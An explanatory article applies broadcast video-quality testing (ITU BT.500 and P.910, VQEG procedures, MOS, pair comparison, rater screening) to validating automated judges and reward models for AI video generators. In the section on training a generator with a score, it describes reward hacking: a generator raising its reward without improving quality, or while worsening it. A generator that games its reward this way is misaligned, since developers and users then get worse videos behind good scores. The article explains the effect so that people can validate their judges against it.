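# What broadcast quality testing teaches about validating automated judges of generated video

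## Human ratings, automated judges and how video generators use them

Video quality assessment measures how good a video looks to viewers. A laboratory can show clips to a panel of viewers and collect their ratings, or an engineer can run a program that computes a score from the video. Panels are slow and expensive, so broadcasters and telecom engineers have spent about fifty years working out when a computed score can replace a panel's ratings.

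Developers of video generators, the AI systems that turn a written prompt into a clip, now face the same question. Typically a team has a program that scores each generated clip, and it wants to use the scores to rank several generators or to train its own generator to score higher. Both uses assume that people would prefer the clips with higher scores. If they don't, a ranking misleads its readers, and training does more damage because it changes the generator.

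An *automated judge* is any program that scores a video in place of a person. It is a *benchmark metric* when developers use it to compare generators, and a *reward model* when they train a generator to raise its score. The same program can be both. *FIRM-Video* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on building such judges, also describes using them to filter training data and to pick the best of several candidate clips.

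### Why television needed human viewers

With analog television, an engineer could feed a test pattern into the equipment, measure the output, and be fairly confident that ordinary programmes would come through equally well. Wolf (1996) explained in *Why Develop New Metrics for Digital Video Systems?* that this no longer worked with digital compression, because a digital system's behaviour changes with the scene. In tests of the high-capacity links that broadcasters used over long distances, viewers rated the same system anywhere from 2.16 to 4.64 on a five-point scale, depending on the video it carried. Compression also introduced faults that analog instruments could not measure, such as blocks, smearing and jerky motion.

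*How to Test Compressed Digital Television* (1994) described tests with human viewers (subjective testing) as the only alternative to the inadequate analog measurements. Such tests measured relative quality reliably, but they were slow and expensive, and no standard computed measure for digital video existed yet.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, publishes the rules for these tests as "Recommendations". The one for television is BT.500, first issued in 1974 and now in force as ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023). Its opening pages explain that engineers must supplement computed measurements with human ratings because the measurements may not fully characterise how a system performs. The counterpart for multimedia is P.910, whose latest freely available text is ITU's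 *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023). ITU approved a new edition on 29 July 2026, but at first released it only to registered users.

The usual product of a panel test is a *mean opinion score* (MOS), the average of the ratings that several viewers give one clip. In the commonest design, *absolute category rating* (ACR), viewers watch one clip at a time and pick a labelled grade, from 5 for "excellent" down to 1 for "bad". If N viewers give a clip the ratings u₁ to u_N, then

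MOS = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N) / N.

Another panel would have produced a slightly different average, so BT.500 requires every MOS to have a 95% confidence interval, calculated as the mean ± 1.96 × S / √N, where S is the standard deviation of the ratings and N is the number of viewers. With 16 viewers and a standard deviation of 0.8, the interval is ±0.39 points, so the ratings don't reliably show whether a clip at 3.8 is better than one at 3.6.

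A MOS also depends on the test that produced it, because viewers adjust their use of the scale to the range of quality they see in a session. For this reason, the ITU advises against interpreting most such ratings in absolute terms. A 3.8 from a session full of poor clips does not mean the same thing as a 3.8 from a session of excellent ones, which matters for anyone pooling old ratings of early generators with new ratings of current ones.

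Panels of viewers settled how to measure quality, but not which computed scores to trust. For that, the field relies on the Video Quality Experts Group (VQEG), a forum of researchers and companies that the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, a United States government laboratory, helped set up in 1997. VQEG notes that until then, developers of computed scores had no recognised way to prove how well their programs predicted human ratings. It introduced a public procedure in which everyone involved, including the developers of the competing programs, first agrees on a test plan that fixes the clips, the viewing tests and the statistics. Laboratories that develop no such programs then supervise the trial, and VQEG passes the results to ITU, which has based several Recommendations on them. VQEG's *Projects* page now lists this independent laboratory group as closed because it is no longer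 needed.

### What a judge compares the clip with

VQEG's *Reports from Completed Validation Tests* groups automated judges by how much of the original video they use. A *full-reference* judge compares the processed video directly with the high-quality original, pixel by pixel if necessary. A *reduced-reference* judge compares a small set of features extracted from each, which is useful when the original is at the sending end of a network and the processed video is at the receiving end. A *no-reference* judge uses only the processed video.

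Broadcast quality testing developed around comparison with an original. ITU calls a defect-free source crucial for stable results when viewers compare a reference with a test picture. The six Recommendations on computed measurement that BT.500 lists all use information from the original, with three full-reference and three reduced-reference. A general Recommendation for no-reference measurement was still in preparation when VQEG met in December 2025, according to SIGMM Records' *VQEG Column*. ITU has approved automated judges that need no original, but they take the compressed data stream, or information about it, as input and predict the damage caused by compression.

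A video made from a text prompt has no original to compare it with. Two generators asked for a cat dancing on ice can both produce faultless clips with hardly any matching pixels, so the pixel difference between the clips wouldn't measure the quality of either. Nearly all judges of such video are therefore no-reference.

There are partial exceptions. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers refine generators after their initial training, distinguishes text-to-video from image-to-video, where the user supplies a picture (usually the first frame), and from video-to-video editing, where the user supplies a whole clip. In the last two settings, a judge can at least check whether the output preserves a face or a room layout. The text prompt is also a reference of a kind, since it specifies what should happen, but it leaves open what the result should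 look like.

### The families of automated judges

**Distribution distances** compare a whole set of generated clips with a set of real ones. The best known is Fréchet video distance (FVD). A network originally trained to recognise human actions turns each clip into a list of numbers, and FVD measures the distance between the two resulting clouds of points, so lower is better. FVD can miss faults in motion. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) warped real videos mildly and got an FVD of 317.10. When they warped each frame differently, so that the picture visibly wobbled, they got a better score of 310.52. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) traces the effect to the action-recognition network, whose features respond more to the look of the frames than to flicker between them. With a different network, VideoMAE-v2, the wobbling videos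 score worse. Whichever network is used, FVD applies only to sets of clips and cannot score a single clip.

**Suites of fixed metrics** such as VBench score each clip on separate dimensions, each with its own formula or small network. These measures can be simple. In *ReVAgent* (2026), which uses several of them, imaging quality is the average output of an image-quality network over 32 evenly spaced frames, and aesthetic quality is another such average. Shuffling the 32 frames would change neither score. For motion smoothness, a program reconstructs frames from their neighbours and measures how much they differ from the originals, so a motionless clip should score close to perfect. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) lists weak correlation with human judgment as the most serious limitation of such automatic metrics.

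**Reward models trained on human preferences** learn from people's choices. Viewers see two clips made from the same prompt and say which is better, and the developer fits a network that gives each clip a score r such that the difference in scores predicts the choice. In the standard version, named after Bradley and Terry, the probability that clip A beats clip B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

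If A leads by one point, it should win about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them.

Other reward models learn from ratings. *VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained one on 27,168 clips from more than twenty generators, which annotators had graded from 1 to 5 for visual quality, match with the prompt, and physical plausibility. The labels are not purely human, because the team also had a language model grade the clips and used the average where its score differed from the annotator's by two points. In one batch of 14,853 scores, about one in seven had a two-point gap.

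**VLM judges** are general vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. A developer instructs the model to grade a video from sampled frames. It needs no training on ratings, so it is quick to adopt. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) uses a VLM judge in two ways. In the first, the model grades each clip from 1 to 5 for reasoning (weighted 0.4), consistency over time (0.3) and aesthetics (0.3), and the weighted sum is the clip's total. In the second, the model receives two clips at once and names a winner or a tie.

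The last two families overlap considerably. The judge built by He and colleagues and *RewardVerse* (2026), a more recent reward model, both start from a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The important difference for validation is whether a judge has learned from human ratings of videos, and which videos were rated. A judge trained on the output of older generators has no track record on the faults of newer ones.

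### How a score trains a generator

Developers first train a generator on a very large collection of videos, and only afterwards adjust it towards what people want. A common method for the second stage is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, describe in detail. Stripped down, it is a loop:

1. Give the generator a prompt and have it make a group of different clips.
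2. Run the reward model on each clip.
3. Compare each score with the average of the group.
4. Adjust the generator so that clips like the above-average ones become more likely and clips like the below-average ones less likely.
5. Repeat with new prompts, many thousands of times.

Step 3 compares the clips by calculating each one's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four clips score 2, 3, 3 and 4, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 0.71, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce clips like the last and less likely to produce clips like the first, while the two in the middle have no effect.

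This arithmetic makes errors that differ between clips more important to validation than errors shared by all of them. A judge that is half a point too generous on every clip does no harm here, because the subtraction cancels the half point. But if the judge gives extra credit for saturated colour, the more saturated clips in each group gain an advantage, and the loop pushes the generator towards saturated colour at every step. When the clips are nearly equal in quality, the division worsens the problem by scaling up even tiny differences in score.

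Many current generators turn a given starting noise into a video by a fixed calculation, so developers add randomness along the way to get groups of videos with enough variety, as Liu and colleagues describe. Developers also usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original generator, in the form that Li and colleagues set out. The penalty limits how much the judge's scores can change the generator, whether those scores are right or wrong.

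GRPO is one of several methods. ByteDance's *Seedance 1.0* (2025) skips the group comparison and adjusts the generator directly to maximise the combined scores of several reward models, which worked better than GRPO in its developers' own trials. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model and trains the generator on pairs of clips already marked as better and worse. Reward-based training has become a regular stage of production. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), for example, places reinforcement learning, the general name for learning from rewards, between fine-tuning on selected examples and the final step that makes the model faster. *Helios* (2026), however, dropped reinforcement learning after a trial run made the videos worse.

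*Reward hacking* occurs when a generator raises its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, or while making it worse. *GARDO* (2025) attributes this to the reward model being an imperfect proxy for what people prefer. Training on the reward also keeps changing the videos that the judge has to score. A judge may agree well with people on clips the generator made before this training, but after ten thousand updates the generator may produce clips unlike any in the original test.

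Developers still use human ratings for the final evaluation. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) trains on four learned rewards and then has a human artist compare the results, marking each as good, same or bad. *Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports ratings on six dimensions, using a 1-to-5 scale familiar to television engineers. On one of these dimensions, motion, the model scored 3.75 and its predecessor scored 2.39.

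### How far the broadcast analogy carries

Much of what broadcast testing teaches also applies to generated video. Both fields use computed scores because panels cost too much. Li and colleagues write in 2026 that reliable human supervision of motion and other changes over time is scarce and expensive, so developers fall back on proxies that may be biased. This is nearly the same complaint as in 1994. Raters are also noisy in both fields. ITU warns that results can differ systematically between laboratories, and Liu and colleagues describe how annotators' inconsistent choices lead video reward models to learn superficial shortcuts. Wolf's finding about scenes has a counterpart too, since a generator that handles a landscape well may fail on two people shaking hands, and a test with too few prompts will miss that failure.

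The analogy is weaker for the kinds of errors that can occur. Compression damages a known picture. A goal scored in the stadium is still a goal on the screen, even if it is blurred or broken into blocks, and the damage depends heavily on a few technical settings. One of ITU's approved judges, P.1204.1, predicts the MOS from the type of compression, the resolution, the frame rate and the data rate, without processing the picture. SIGMM Records reported that on a set of game streams from the platform Twitch, its predictions reached a correlation of 0.92 with viewers' ratings, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match. On another set of game videos the correlation was only 0.59, so the method has limits even for compressed video. It would not work for generated video, because the data rate carries no information about errors such as a cat with five legs.

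A generated video can be sharp and well lit but show the wrong event. For example, a glass may fall without breaking, or a door may open when the prompt asks for it to close. Figures from Zhang and colleagues suggest that such faults now matter more than visual ones. They used a checking procedure to grade 29,348 generated clips on picture quality, on how well they followed the prompt, and on whether the events made physical and everyday sense. Grades for picture quality clustered near the top, while grades for the other two varied widely.

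Current judges are also worse at assessing whether the events in a clip make sense, which broadcasting never had to measure. Zhang and colleagues had experts grade 250 clips and compared eight general vision-language models with them. GPT-5 was off by an average of 0.62 points on a five-point scale when rating how well clips followed the prompt, and by 1.66 when rating whether events made sense. Seven of the eight models had their largest error on this second dimension; the exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did worst on picture quality. A judge's accuracy on blur and flicker is therefore poor evidence of its accuracy on events, and a team needs to test the two separately.

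Research on measuring the quality of generated video is newer than the generators themselves. *Quality Prediction of AI Generated Images and Videos* (2024) found that the data sets for testing new metrics were too small or lacked representative content. VQEG has since opened a working group, *Subjective and objective assessment of GenAI content (SOGAI)*, to standardise both the human tests and the computed scores. Broadcasters have asked their panels for decades how good a video looks, but the group considers that question too coarse for generated content. Viewers need separate questions about whether the clip fits the prompt and whether it is plausible. VQEG expects them to disagree more over these answers, because people interpret prompts differently.

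## Choosing the question, the rating scale and the test videos

Before recruiting raters, a team has to decide what to ask them, how they will answer and which clips they will see. Any of these decisions can change which generator ranks highest, and therefore which automated judge appears to agree with people.

### What to ask about "quality"

ITU's rules for television allow a test organiser to ask viewers to rate overall picture quality, or to define quality as a set of specific attributes. The overall question is risky for generated video because one viewer may mark a clip down for a blurry background while another marks it up for following the prompt. Their average rating then describes neither opinion.

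Careless wording can also merge two questions. In the user study for *MAD* (2026), a system that generates driving videos, the item on general quality was which video people preferred, followed by "In other words which video is harder to distinguish from real video?" A viewer may prefer the more dramatic clip but find the duller one more real. The item on motion had a similar problem because it covered both fluid movement and sensible driving, and a car can move smoothly while driving on the wrong side of the road.

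Two large datasets from 2026 split quality more carefully, and in different ways. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Quality Assessment for AI-Generated Human-Centric Videos*, describe HVEval+, a set of 20,000 clips of people that 24 generators made from 1,000 prompts. Raters scored each clip three times:

- *Spatial quality* covers what a viewer could see in still frames, such as distorted bodies, artifacts, colour and aesthetics.
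- *Temporal quality* covers consistency over time, smoothness, flicker and stutter.
- *Text-video correspondence* is the match with the prompt.

Raters also answered a yes/no question specific to the prompt's category. For prompts that ask for something countable, such as three claps, a yes or no works better than a grade.

*TREND-10K* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes both real and generated videos among its 10,000 clips, so its questions had to work for both. They cover technical quality (clarity, noise, compression, smoothness and inconsistencies over time), aesthetic quality (composition, lighting, rhythm and mood) and "AIGC-trace", which is how strongly the picture looks AI-generated, ignoring watermarks and titles. There is no question about the prompt, because real videos don't have one.

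Neither dataset has a separate score for whether events make sense, the dimension on which Zhang and colleagues found most current judges weakest. In HVEval+, a clip of a falling glass that bounces smoothly instead of breaking could score well on both spatial and temporal quality. Wu and colleagues devote one of their seven prompt categories to physical authenticity, but a team that cares about plausible events in every clip should ask about them for every clip.

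Rating each dimension separately can expose weaknesses that an overall score would hide. On HVEval+, scores from Q-Align, a judge of visual quality, had a rank correlation of 0.77 with people's ratings of spatial quality (1 would mean an identical order), but only 0.47 with their ratings of prompt match. For VQAScore, which measures how well a picture fits a text, the correlations were 0.24 for spatial quality and 0.53 for prompt match.

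Asking separate questions doesn't guarantee that raters will judge each quality separately, though. VBench's aesthetic score ignores frame order, yet on HVEval+ it correlated almost as well with temporal quality (0.38) as with spatial quality (0.41). Generators that produce attractive frames may also tend to produce good motion, or raters may grade motion more generously when the picture is attractive. A team could find out by having some raters judge only the motion.

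A question about overall preference is still useful for ranking. In *MSBench* (2026), a benchmark for videos with several scripted shots, no automated score for a single dimension matched people's preference in more than 63.6% of decided comparisons, while a combined score matched it in 67.1%. People evidently weigh several things at once, so a team that wants to know their overall preference has to ask for it directly.

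### How viewers answer

ITU lists the July 2026 edition of P.910 as in force. Papers that cite a 2025 edition probably have the date wrong, because Fora Soft, a software company that publishes guides to video testing, says the July 2026 edition replaced the 2023 one.

The table sets out the main methods, taken from P.910's 2023 text and BT.500.

| Method | What the viewer sees | What the viewer answers | Usable for text-to-video? |
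|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute category rating (ACR) | One clip | A grade from 5 (excellent) to 1 (bad) | Yes |
| ACR with hidden reference | One clip at a time, with the originals mixed in unannounced | The same grade | No |
| Degradation category rating | The original, then the processed clip | Damage, from 5 (imperceptible) to 1 (very annoying) | No |
| Double-stimulus continuous scale | Both versions, without knowing which is the original | A mark on a continuous line for each | No |
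| Comparison category rating | Two clips | The second against the first, from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better) | Yes, with clips from two generators |
| Pair comparison | Two clips | Which is better | Yes |

ACR is the fastest method and suits large sets of clearly different clips, but it separates similar ones poorly. According to Fora Soft, which quotes P.910's 2023 text, ACR rarely resolves a difference in MOS below 0.5 points with 24 viewers, or below 0.7 with 15.

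The hidden-reference version removes the effect of a viewer's like or dislike of the scene. The analyst takes the viewer's grade for the processed clip, subtracts the same viewer's grade for the original, and adds 5. Someone who gives the original a 4 and the processed clip a 3 contributes a score of 4.

Degradation rating is better for small losses of fidelity because the viewer has just seen the original. However, its scale has no grade for a clip that looks better than its source. The double-stimulus continuous scale suits tests whose clips don't cover the full range of quality. Viewers mark both the original and the test clip, but only the difference between the two marks counts, and the ITU warns against translating the result into words such as "good" or "fair".

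Without an original, the three methods that depend on one can't be used. A real video of a cat on ice can't serve as the hidden reference in an ACR test, because subtracting its grade from a generated cat video's grade would compare two different scenes. For image-to-video and editing, viewers can still see the user's picture or clip first and judge the output against it.

*Comparative Study of Subjective Video Quality Assessment Test Methods in Crowdsourcing* (Naderi and Cutler, 2025) tested how much the choice of rating method matters. Online raters judged degraded versions of 15 videos of people talking to a camera, using two methods, ACR with hidden reference and comparison rating. The hidden-reference test took about half the time and money, but the two methods led to different engineering decisions. For good 1080p sources, quality stopped improving at about 8,000 kilobits per second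 with one method and about 4,900 with the other.

Naderi and Cutler then had viewers compare five critical pairs directly. With good sources, comparison rating agreed with the direct choices on all five pairs and hidden-reference rating on two. With weaker sources, comparison rating agreed on three and hidden-reference rating on one. Five pairs is a very small sample, and two comparison methods might agree because they are similar. But SIGMM Records also reports a study of live sports streaming in which pair comparison was better than ACR at finding the best resolution. Comparison therefore seems the safer choice when the candidates are close in quality.

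Finer scales are a less promising remedy. The 2023 edition of ITU's P.910 lists extra scale levels among "controversial changes". According to Fora Soft, the text explains that they make the task harder without making the MOS more accurate. BT.500 cites a study that favoured an 11-grade numerical scale over graphic and ratio scales when there is no reference, but that comparison gives no reason to abandon five grades.

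### How the mix of clips moves the scores

An annex to ITU's BT.500 describes a study in which four laboratories in different countries showed viewers the same test pictures in two series. Most of the other pictures had slight damage in one series and severe damage in the other. Under degradation rating and a comparison method, viewers gave the test pictures lower ratings in the series with mostly slight damage. The double-stimulus continuous scale showed no such effect, but it needs an original, so developers of text-to-video generators cannot use it. The study did not cover ACR, but BT.500 warns that most methods are sensitive to the range of quality shown.

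To reduce such shifts, BT.500 recommends showing the full range of quality in every session or, if that isn't possible, adding some very good and very bad examples as anchors. The organiser can tell viewers that these are the extremes (direct anchoring) or scatter them through the session unannounced (indirect anchoring). A team testing generated video could use a few excellent real clips and some output from an old, weak generator as anchors, and reuse them whenever it repeats the test with new generators.

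Other precautions deal with the order of the clips and the viewer's state:

- Practice clips show the range and kinds of faults, using different content from the test itself.
- About five dummy clips open the first session, and the analyst discards their ratings.
- The order is random, and the organiser balances it so that tiredness doesn't always fall on the same generator.
- A session lasts no more than half an hour.

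BT.500 also describes a version of single-clip rating that shows every clip three times and discards the first round of ratings. It takes 45 seconds per clip instead of 23, but the ratings depend less on the order of the clips. Jia and colleagues gave raters more practice. Each rater studied 32 training clips with reference scores and explanations, and the team then discarded the rater's first 100 ratings without telling them. Reference scores probably make raters more consistent, but they may also teach raters the organisers' taste.

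The spread of quality among the test videos also affects how accurate an automated judge appears. For *AVGen-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video with sound, experts rated whether generators played the notes that the prompt requested. Every generator did badly, so the ratings bunched at the bottom of the scale. The automated score correlated with them at only 0.55, compared with 0.83 or more on the other five dimensions. The developers attribute the low correlation to the bunching, but the experts also agreed with each other far less about pitch than about anything else, so the question may have been hard to answer.

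Test videos that vary very widely in quality can make a judge look better than it is. The generators in HVEval+ range from a 2023 model that made 16 frames at 256 × 256 pixels to commercial systems of 2024 and 2025 that made more than a hundred at 1280 × 720. A judge can reach a respectable correlation on that set just by telling old generators from newer ones. To find out whether the judge can separate two current generators, a team needs a second set with a narrow range of quality, made up of the clips the team has to choose between.

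Broadcasters choose source clips that are "critical but not unduly so", meaning that the clips stress the system but could still appear in a normal programme. BT.500 recommends at least four, half of them definitely critical and half moderately so, because results from easy material don't predict results from hard material. It also gives two simple formulas for measuring variety. Spatial information is the amount of edge detail in the busiest frame, and temporal information is the largest change between consecutive frames.

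In text-to-video tests, prompts replace source clips, and those formulas cannot measure how hard a prompt is. Wu and colleagues therefore sorted their prompts by what could go wrong, using 22 subcategories under headings such as counting, emotion, interaction and spatial awareness. Four prompts would be far too few to cover so many kinds of failure.

Jia and colleagues based most of their test clips on what people currently watch. Every month their program collected more than a thousand videos from YouTube's trending lists in eight regions, worked out the mix of topics, and found similar clips that were free of copyright problems. It also turned the topics into prompts for generators including Sora, Veo and Kling. The found and generated clips together numbered 7,000. The other 3,000 clips came from existing datasets, and the team drew these equally from five levels of quality so that poor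 and excellent clips were both well represented.

### From pair votes to Bradley-Terry scores

Suppose viewers compare three generators, A, B and C, 30 times per pair, always using two clips made from the same prompt. A beats B by 18 to 12, B beats C by 18 to 12, and A beats C by 26 to 4. In total, A has 44 wins, B has 30 and C has 16.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each generator a positive strength p and predicts that

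P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B).

This is the same formula that reward models use, with the score r equal to the natural logarithm of p. To fit the model, a program looks for strengths that predict the right total number of wins for every generator. For A, that means

30 × p_A / (p_A + p_B) + 30 × p_A / (p_A + p_C) = 44.

The program starts with all strengths equal to 1. In each round, it replaces each generator's strength with its total wins divided by the sum, over its opponents, of 30 / (own strength + opponent's strength). A is 2.75 times as strong as C after one round and 3.5 times as strong after two, and the ratio settles at 4. Only ratios matter, so we can set C to 1, which makes B 2 and A 4. A should then win 20 of its 30 comparisons with B and 24 of its 30 with C, or 44 in total. Taking logarithms of the strengths gives scores of 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C.

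The fitted model predicts 20 wins for A over B and 24 over C, but viewers gave A 18 and 26. On its own, 18 to 12 is weak evidence that A is better than B, since 30 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 36% of the time. The model also uses the results against C, where A did much better than B.

Because the model uses common opponents in this way, it can rank many generators from few votes per pair. *MSBench* ranks 14 generators, which form 91 pairs, from 600 judgments, an average of fewer than seven per pair. It counts a tie as half a win for each side and adds half a notional win per generator, which helps keep the scores finite if a generator never loses.

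These scores show which generator people prefer and how consistently, even when the difference is too small for ACR to detect, but not whether any of the generators is good. The same 44, 30 and 16 wins could come from generators that viewers would grade 4.6, 4.4 and 4.2, or 1.8, 1.6 and 1.4. In the *AVGen-Bench* pitch test, for example, the best generator's automated score was 11 out of 100, but a pair test would still have produced a winner. *AVGen-Bench* used single-clip ratings for pitch and legible text, and pair comparison for its other four dimensions.

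Pair scores also apply only within the group of items that viewers compared. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), a dataset of compressed video, has pair scores for different versions of the same source clip. These scores cannot be used to compare one source with another, so the dataset also includes mean opinion scores.

Ratings can also lose their absolute meaning if the analyst standardises them. Wu and colleagues subtract each rater's average from that rater's grades, divide by the rater's standard deviation, and rescale so that the rater's average becomes 50. This removes differences in strictness between raters, but the final scores would have been the same if every grade in the study had been one point lower. A 60 in HVEval+ means that the clip was better than the rater's average clip, so a team cannot read it as "good enough to release".

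### Matching the method to the purpose

Pair comparison on shared prompts is usually the best choice for **ranking generators**, with a separate vote for each dimension that matters. Its drawback is the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2 per prompt for n generators. A team can judge a random sample of them, as Wu and colleagues did when they drew 60,000 of the 192,000 same-prompt pairs that the 20,000 clips in HVEval+ could form. It can also stop collecting votes once the ranking is stable. In *RAVEN-Eval* (2026), five experts kept voting until the three latest rankings had rank correlations above 0.95 with one another and the average uncertainty of the scores fell below a set limit.

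**Setting a release threshold** calls for ACR with fixed anchors and unstandardised scores, preferably with yes/no questions about serious faults. ITU advises deciding what counts as acceptable before the test begins. An average can also hide rare failures, and BT.500 has a procedure for this that adapts well to generated video. Testers estimate how often material of each difficulty occurs in practice, measure quality at each difficulty, and weight the quality results by those frequencies. For example, if 10% of users' prompts are hard, and viewers reject 40% of the clips from hard prompts and 2% of the rest, then about 6% of all clips are unacceptable. A team can compare that figure with its limit.

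For **training a reward model**, pairs of clips from the same prompt work well, because methods such as GRPO only compare clips within a prompt's group. A team that will also use the model to filter training data needs ratings as well, since a filter has to reject a whole group when every clip in it is bad. Several recent projects collect both. For *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), people compared the output of nine generators in pairs and also rated each video alone. Where the ratings clearly contradicted a pair vote, the ratings took precedence. That rule makes sense for reasoning tasks, which have a right answer, but for aesthetics it would discard the small preferences that pair comparison is best at detecting.

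## Recruiting, training and screening raters

A MOS gives careless and careful viewers' ratings equal weight, so organisers check and train viewers before a test, and analysts look for unreliable ones afterwards.

### Before the first clip

Under ITU's BT.500, the organiser generally checks each viewer's eyesight on a standard chart, with glasses if the viewer needs them. The organiser also checks colour vision, for instance with Ishihara plates, which hide numbers among coloured dots. Under P.910, checks before the test are optional. With generated video, colour vision affects more than ratings of picture quality, because someone who can't tell red from green can't say whether a clip shows the red car in the prompt. An eye chart doesn't show whether a rater understands a long prompt, so a team also needs a reading check.

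BT.500 accepts both experts and ordinary viewers, but not people who know the system under test because they worked on it. When the test is meant to validate an automated judge, this should exclude the developers of both the judge and the generators. ITU also asks organisers to report the panel's expertise and as many details about its members as possible, such as age, gender and occupation. Differences in skill between panels may explain why laboratories sometimes get systematically different results.

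The instructions cover the method, the likely faults, the scale and the timing. Training clips show different scenes from the test clips, but their faults should be about as easy to see as those in the test. For generated video, the instructions also have to settle cases that never came up in television. For example, if the prompt asks for a cat with five legs, raters need to know whether the fifth leg is an error.

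### How many raters

Under BT.500, a study should have at least 15 viewers unless the chosen method specifies a different number, and an organiser who uses fewer must label the study "informal". According to Fora Soft, the 2023 edition of P.910 requires at least 24 raters per clip in a controlled setting and at least 35 in an uncontrolled one, such as raters' own homes. It allows 15 only for a pilot study. The July 2026 edition may have changed these figures.

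The minimums apply after screening, so a team has to recruit extra people. If it expects to lose one rater in ten, it needs 27 to end up with 24, or 39 to end up with 35.

Small panels can detect only large differences. According to Fora Soft, P.910's guidance is that nine raters can rarely detect a difference below 1.1 points on the five-point scale, and six can rarely detect one below 1.5. Beyond a certain panel size, extra raters add little precision. In *CGVQM+D* (Jindal, Sadaka and colleagues, 2025), a study of faults in rendered game graphics, 20 people rated clips on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding the fifth rater narrowed the average confidence interval by 1.83 points, while adding the twentieth narrowed it by only 0.12.

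For developers who can't recruit a panel, P.910 also offers a method that ITU calls "few observers with repetitions", in which four to six team members rate every clip several times. This can work for obvious faults, but repetition only averages out random variation in each person's ratings. It can't correct for a taste that the whole team shares, so the method is a poor basis for validating the team's own judge.

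### The BT.500 rejection rule

After the test, the analyst compares each rater with the rest of the panel. ITU's best-known rule for this has four steps:

1. For each clip, calculate the mean rating ū, the standard deviation S and the kurtosis β₂ = m₄ / m₂². Here m₂ is the average squared distance from the mean and m₄ is the average fourth power of that distance. A high kurtosis means that a few extreme ratings cause most of the spread.
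2. If β₂ lies between 2 and 4, treat the ratings as normally distributed and set limits at ū ± 2S. Otherwise, set them at ū ± √20 × S, or about 4.5 standard deviations.
3. For each rater, count the ratings at or above the upper limit (P) and those at or below the lower limit (Q).
4. Reject the rater, and discard all of that rater's ratings, if both of these hold, where L is the number of ratings the rater gave:

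(P + Q) / L > 0.05 and |P − Q| / (P + Q) < 0.3.

Raters meet the first condition if more than one in twenty of their ratings are extreme. They don't meet the second if their extreme ratings fall mostly on one side, as a harsh rater's do, so the analyst keeps them. Suppose someone rates 100 clips, giving 8 extremely high ratings and 5 extremely low ones. The two ratios are 0.13 and 0.23, so the analyst rejects the rater. With 9 high and 4 low, the second ratio is 0.38 and the analyst keeps the rater.

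ITU advises applying the rule only once, and only to small panels of non-experts (fewer than 20 people, for example). P.910's minimum of 24 is above that. In small panels, however, the rule can miss extreme ratings, because an extreme rating also inflates the standard deviation. In a panel of N people, no rating can lie more than (N − 1) / √N standard deviations from the mean, so with fewer than 22 raters, no rating can reach the wider limit in step 2. If 14 people give a clip a 5 and one person gives it a 1, the kurtosis is about 13, so the wider limit applies. The lone 1 is only 3.6 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule doesn't count it as an outlier.

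*A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) reports a case where the rule failed on real data. A software fault had shuffled the scores of four raters in a public Netflix dataset, so their ratings no longer matched the clips they had watched. All four had more than 5% extreme ratings, but the rule rejected only three because the fourth rater's extremes were too lopsided to meet the second condition.

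Rejection also discards a rater's good ratings along with the bad ones. On one set of high-definition television clips, rejecting raters widened the average confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.61 points. When Li and colleagues shuffled the scores of more and more raters, the rejection rule identified only some of those raters.

BT.500 offers a simpler alternative based on correlation. The analyst calculates the Pearson and Spearman correlations between each rater's scores and the panel means, and keeps the lower of the two. For single-clip ratings, the cut-off is 0.7 or the panel's average correlation minus one standard deviation, whichever is lower. The analyst excludes any rater at or below the cut-off. The cut-off falls when the whole panel is erratic, so careless panels are screened less strictly.

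### Four raters and four clips

A small example shows how these rules behave.

| Rater | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Clip 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A and B rank the clips in the same order, and C differs only by tying the last two. Yet the plain means tie clip 1 with clip 2 and clip 3 with clip 4, because of D's scores. Without D, the means are 4.67, 3.67, 2.67 and 2.0, which restores the order. B is the harshest rater, always scoring one point below A, but does not distort the ranking.

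The main BT.500 rule can't reject D, because in a panel of four no rating can lie more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. Correlation screening does reject D, whose correlation with the panel means is only 0.19, below the cut-off of roughly 0.4. The correlations for A, B and C are about 0.9. B passes because subtracting a constant from every rating doesn't change the correlation.

Bias removal, which ITU first published in P.913, corrects for raters' harshness. According to NTIA, the United States agency that includes the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, P.913 held new, less established methods until experts trusted them enough to merge them into P.910. ITU deleted P.913 in February 2024, but papers still cite it.

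To remove bias, the analyst first subtracts each clip's mean rating from every rating of that clip. A rater's bias is the average of the differences for that rater, and the analyst subtracts it from all of the rater's original scores. In the example, the biases are +0.25 for A, −0.75 for B, +0.5 for C and 0 for D. D is the most erratic rater but has no bias, because D's high and low ratings cancel out.

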